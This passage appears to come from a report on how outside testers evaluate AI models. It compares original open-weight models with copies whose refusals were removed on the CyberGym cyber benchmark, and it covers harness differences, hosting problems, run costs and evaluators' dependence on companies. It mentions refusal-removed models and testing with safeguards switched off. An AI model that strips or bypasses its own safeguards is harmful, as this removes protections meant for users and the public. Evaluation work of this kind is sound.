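| The researchers' own runs | 22 | 36 | 6 | 20 |
| Hosted services | 69 | 56 | 22 | 9 |

The uncorrected p-value for the second row is 0.029, so someone who saw only that row might conclude that removing refusals damages the model.

Differences in which tasks were easier or harder can't explain why the ranking flipped. The hosted copy trailed by 10.8 points on the 120 shared CyberGym tasks and by a similar 12.0 points on the other 1,387.

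Several explanations remain. The altered GLM on the hosted service can't be confirmed as the same file the researchers downloaded, and a different editor may have done more damage. The hosted harness allowed three attempts at an answer and up to 202 messages, while the researchers' harness allowed 100 steps and graded the final submission. The serving software, compression and treatment of failed runs may also have differed.

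The original GLM's score depended heavily on the set-up. It passed 69 tasks in the hosted runs and 22 in the researchers' own, a difference of 47. The gap between original and copy was only 13 or 14 tasks either way. A harness that helped one version somewhat more than the other could therefore have reversed the ranking, even if the models were equally skilled.

Limits may also have contributed to the gap. Across all 1,507 hosted tasks, the altered GLM hit a limit in 805 runs, 191 more than the original's 614, and had 180 fewer passes. Limits could account for the whole gap only if nearly all of those 191 extra runs would otherwise have passed, which is unlikely.

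Running the researchers' two GLM files in the harness used for the hosted results would help separate these explanations. If the copy still scored higher than the original, the likelier cause of the reversal would be the hosted file or the way the service ran it. If the original scored higher, the likelier cause would be the harness.

Two models with nearly equal totals can pass quite different sets of tasks. In DeepSeek's hosted results, the original passed 717 CyberGym tasks and the copy 716, but on 429 tasks one passed and the other failed. Some of those differences are probably luck, since a second run of the same model would also pass some different tasks, but we can't tell how many from single runs.

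### What outside testers can't easily do

Outside evaluators often have only days to learn how a model works best, while the company that made it has months. Epoch AI found that changing the harness alone moved SWE-bench Verified scores by up to 11 points for GPT-5 and up to 15 for the open-weight Kimi K2 Thinking. Evaluators also improve their own harnesses, so their older results are hard to compare with new ones. Epoch AI, for example, significantly upgraded its SWE-bench harness in February 2026. It also uses only the 484 tasks it has validated on its own machines.

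Hosting companies can also cause problems for testers who use them to run open-weight models. In Epoch AI's tests, some hosts returned errors or empty replies, and others cut answers short. One ran OpenAI's gpt-oss at the same effort level whatever the tester requested. Epoch AI found that hosts had more trouble with new models, which are the ones people most want tested.

CAISI downloaded DeepSeek's and Z.ai's models and ran them on its own servers. Vals AI's *GLM 5.2* lists Z.ai's service as the host, with effort set to maximum and a limit of 131,072 output tokens. That limit is 32 times the 4,096 tokens at which one altered copy of GLM-4.7-Flash failed to answer half its arithmetic problems.

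Repeated runs are expensive. Artificial Analysis reports that GPT-6 Astra generated 54.3 million output tokens on its Intelligence Index at maximum effort. At OpenAI's price of $50 per million, the output alone cost about $2,700. Agent tests can cost far more. ARC Prize lists 12 runs of GPT-6 Astra on its private games, one for each harness and effort level, which cost about $359,000 in total. Running each one five times would have cost nearly $1.8 million. Even on GPQA Diamond, which testers usually run 8 to 32 times, Epoch AI used four runs per host to save money.

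A single run can make a model's results look more stable than they are. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that GPT-5 Pro solved six of 48 problems in OpenAI's web app and six in Epoch AI's own harness. It solved eight different problems across the two runs, but only four of them both times.

Independent testers may also depend on the companies they are checking. To evaluate GPT-5.6 Sol, METR needed OpenAI to provide the model's private reasoning and a "railfree" version, apparently one with fewer safeguards. Because OpenAI had shared sensitive information, its communications and legal team had to approve METR's post before publication. METR still published a finding that was surely unwelcome to OpenAI, but readers can't tell whether the review changed anything. CAISI likewise tested the American models' capabilities on versions that ordinary customers can't get, with the system-level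 safeguards switched off.

Companies can also quote an outsider's result selectively. OpenAI's launch announcement for GPT-6 Astra quotes Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation as saying that the model used actions more efficiently than the human baseline on 96% of levels. According to ARC Prize's own report, the model achieved this with the harness adapted to OpenAI's models.

Some testers want common rules for these arrangements. METR (2025) says its staff contributed to AEF-1, a standard for the independence, access and transparency of outside evaluations.

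Anyone can download an open-weight model and its refusal-removed copy and compare them without a company's permission. The main obstacles are hardware and time. Zabihi and Pelaseyed used eight data-centre chips to run each version of DeepSeek and four for each version of GLM, and even then could report only one run per task.
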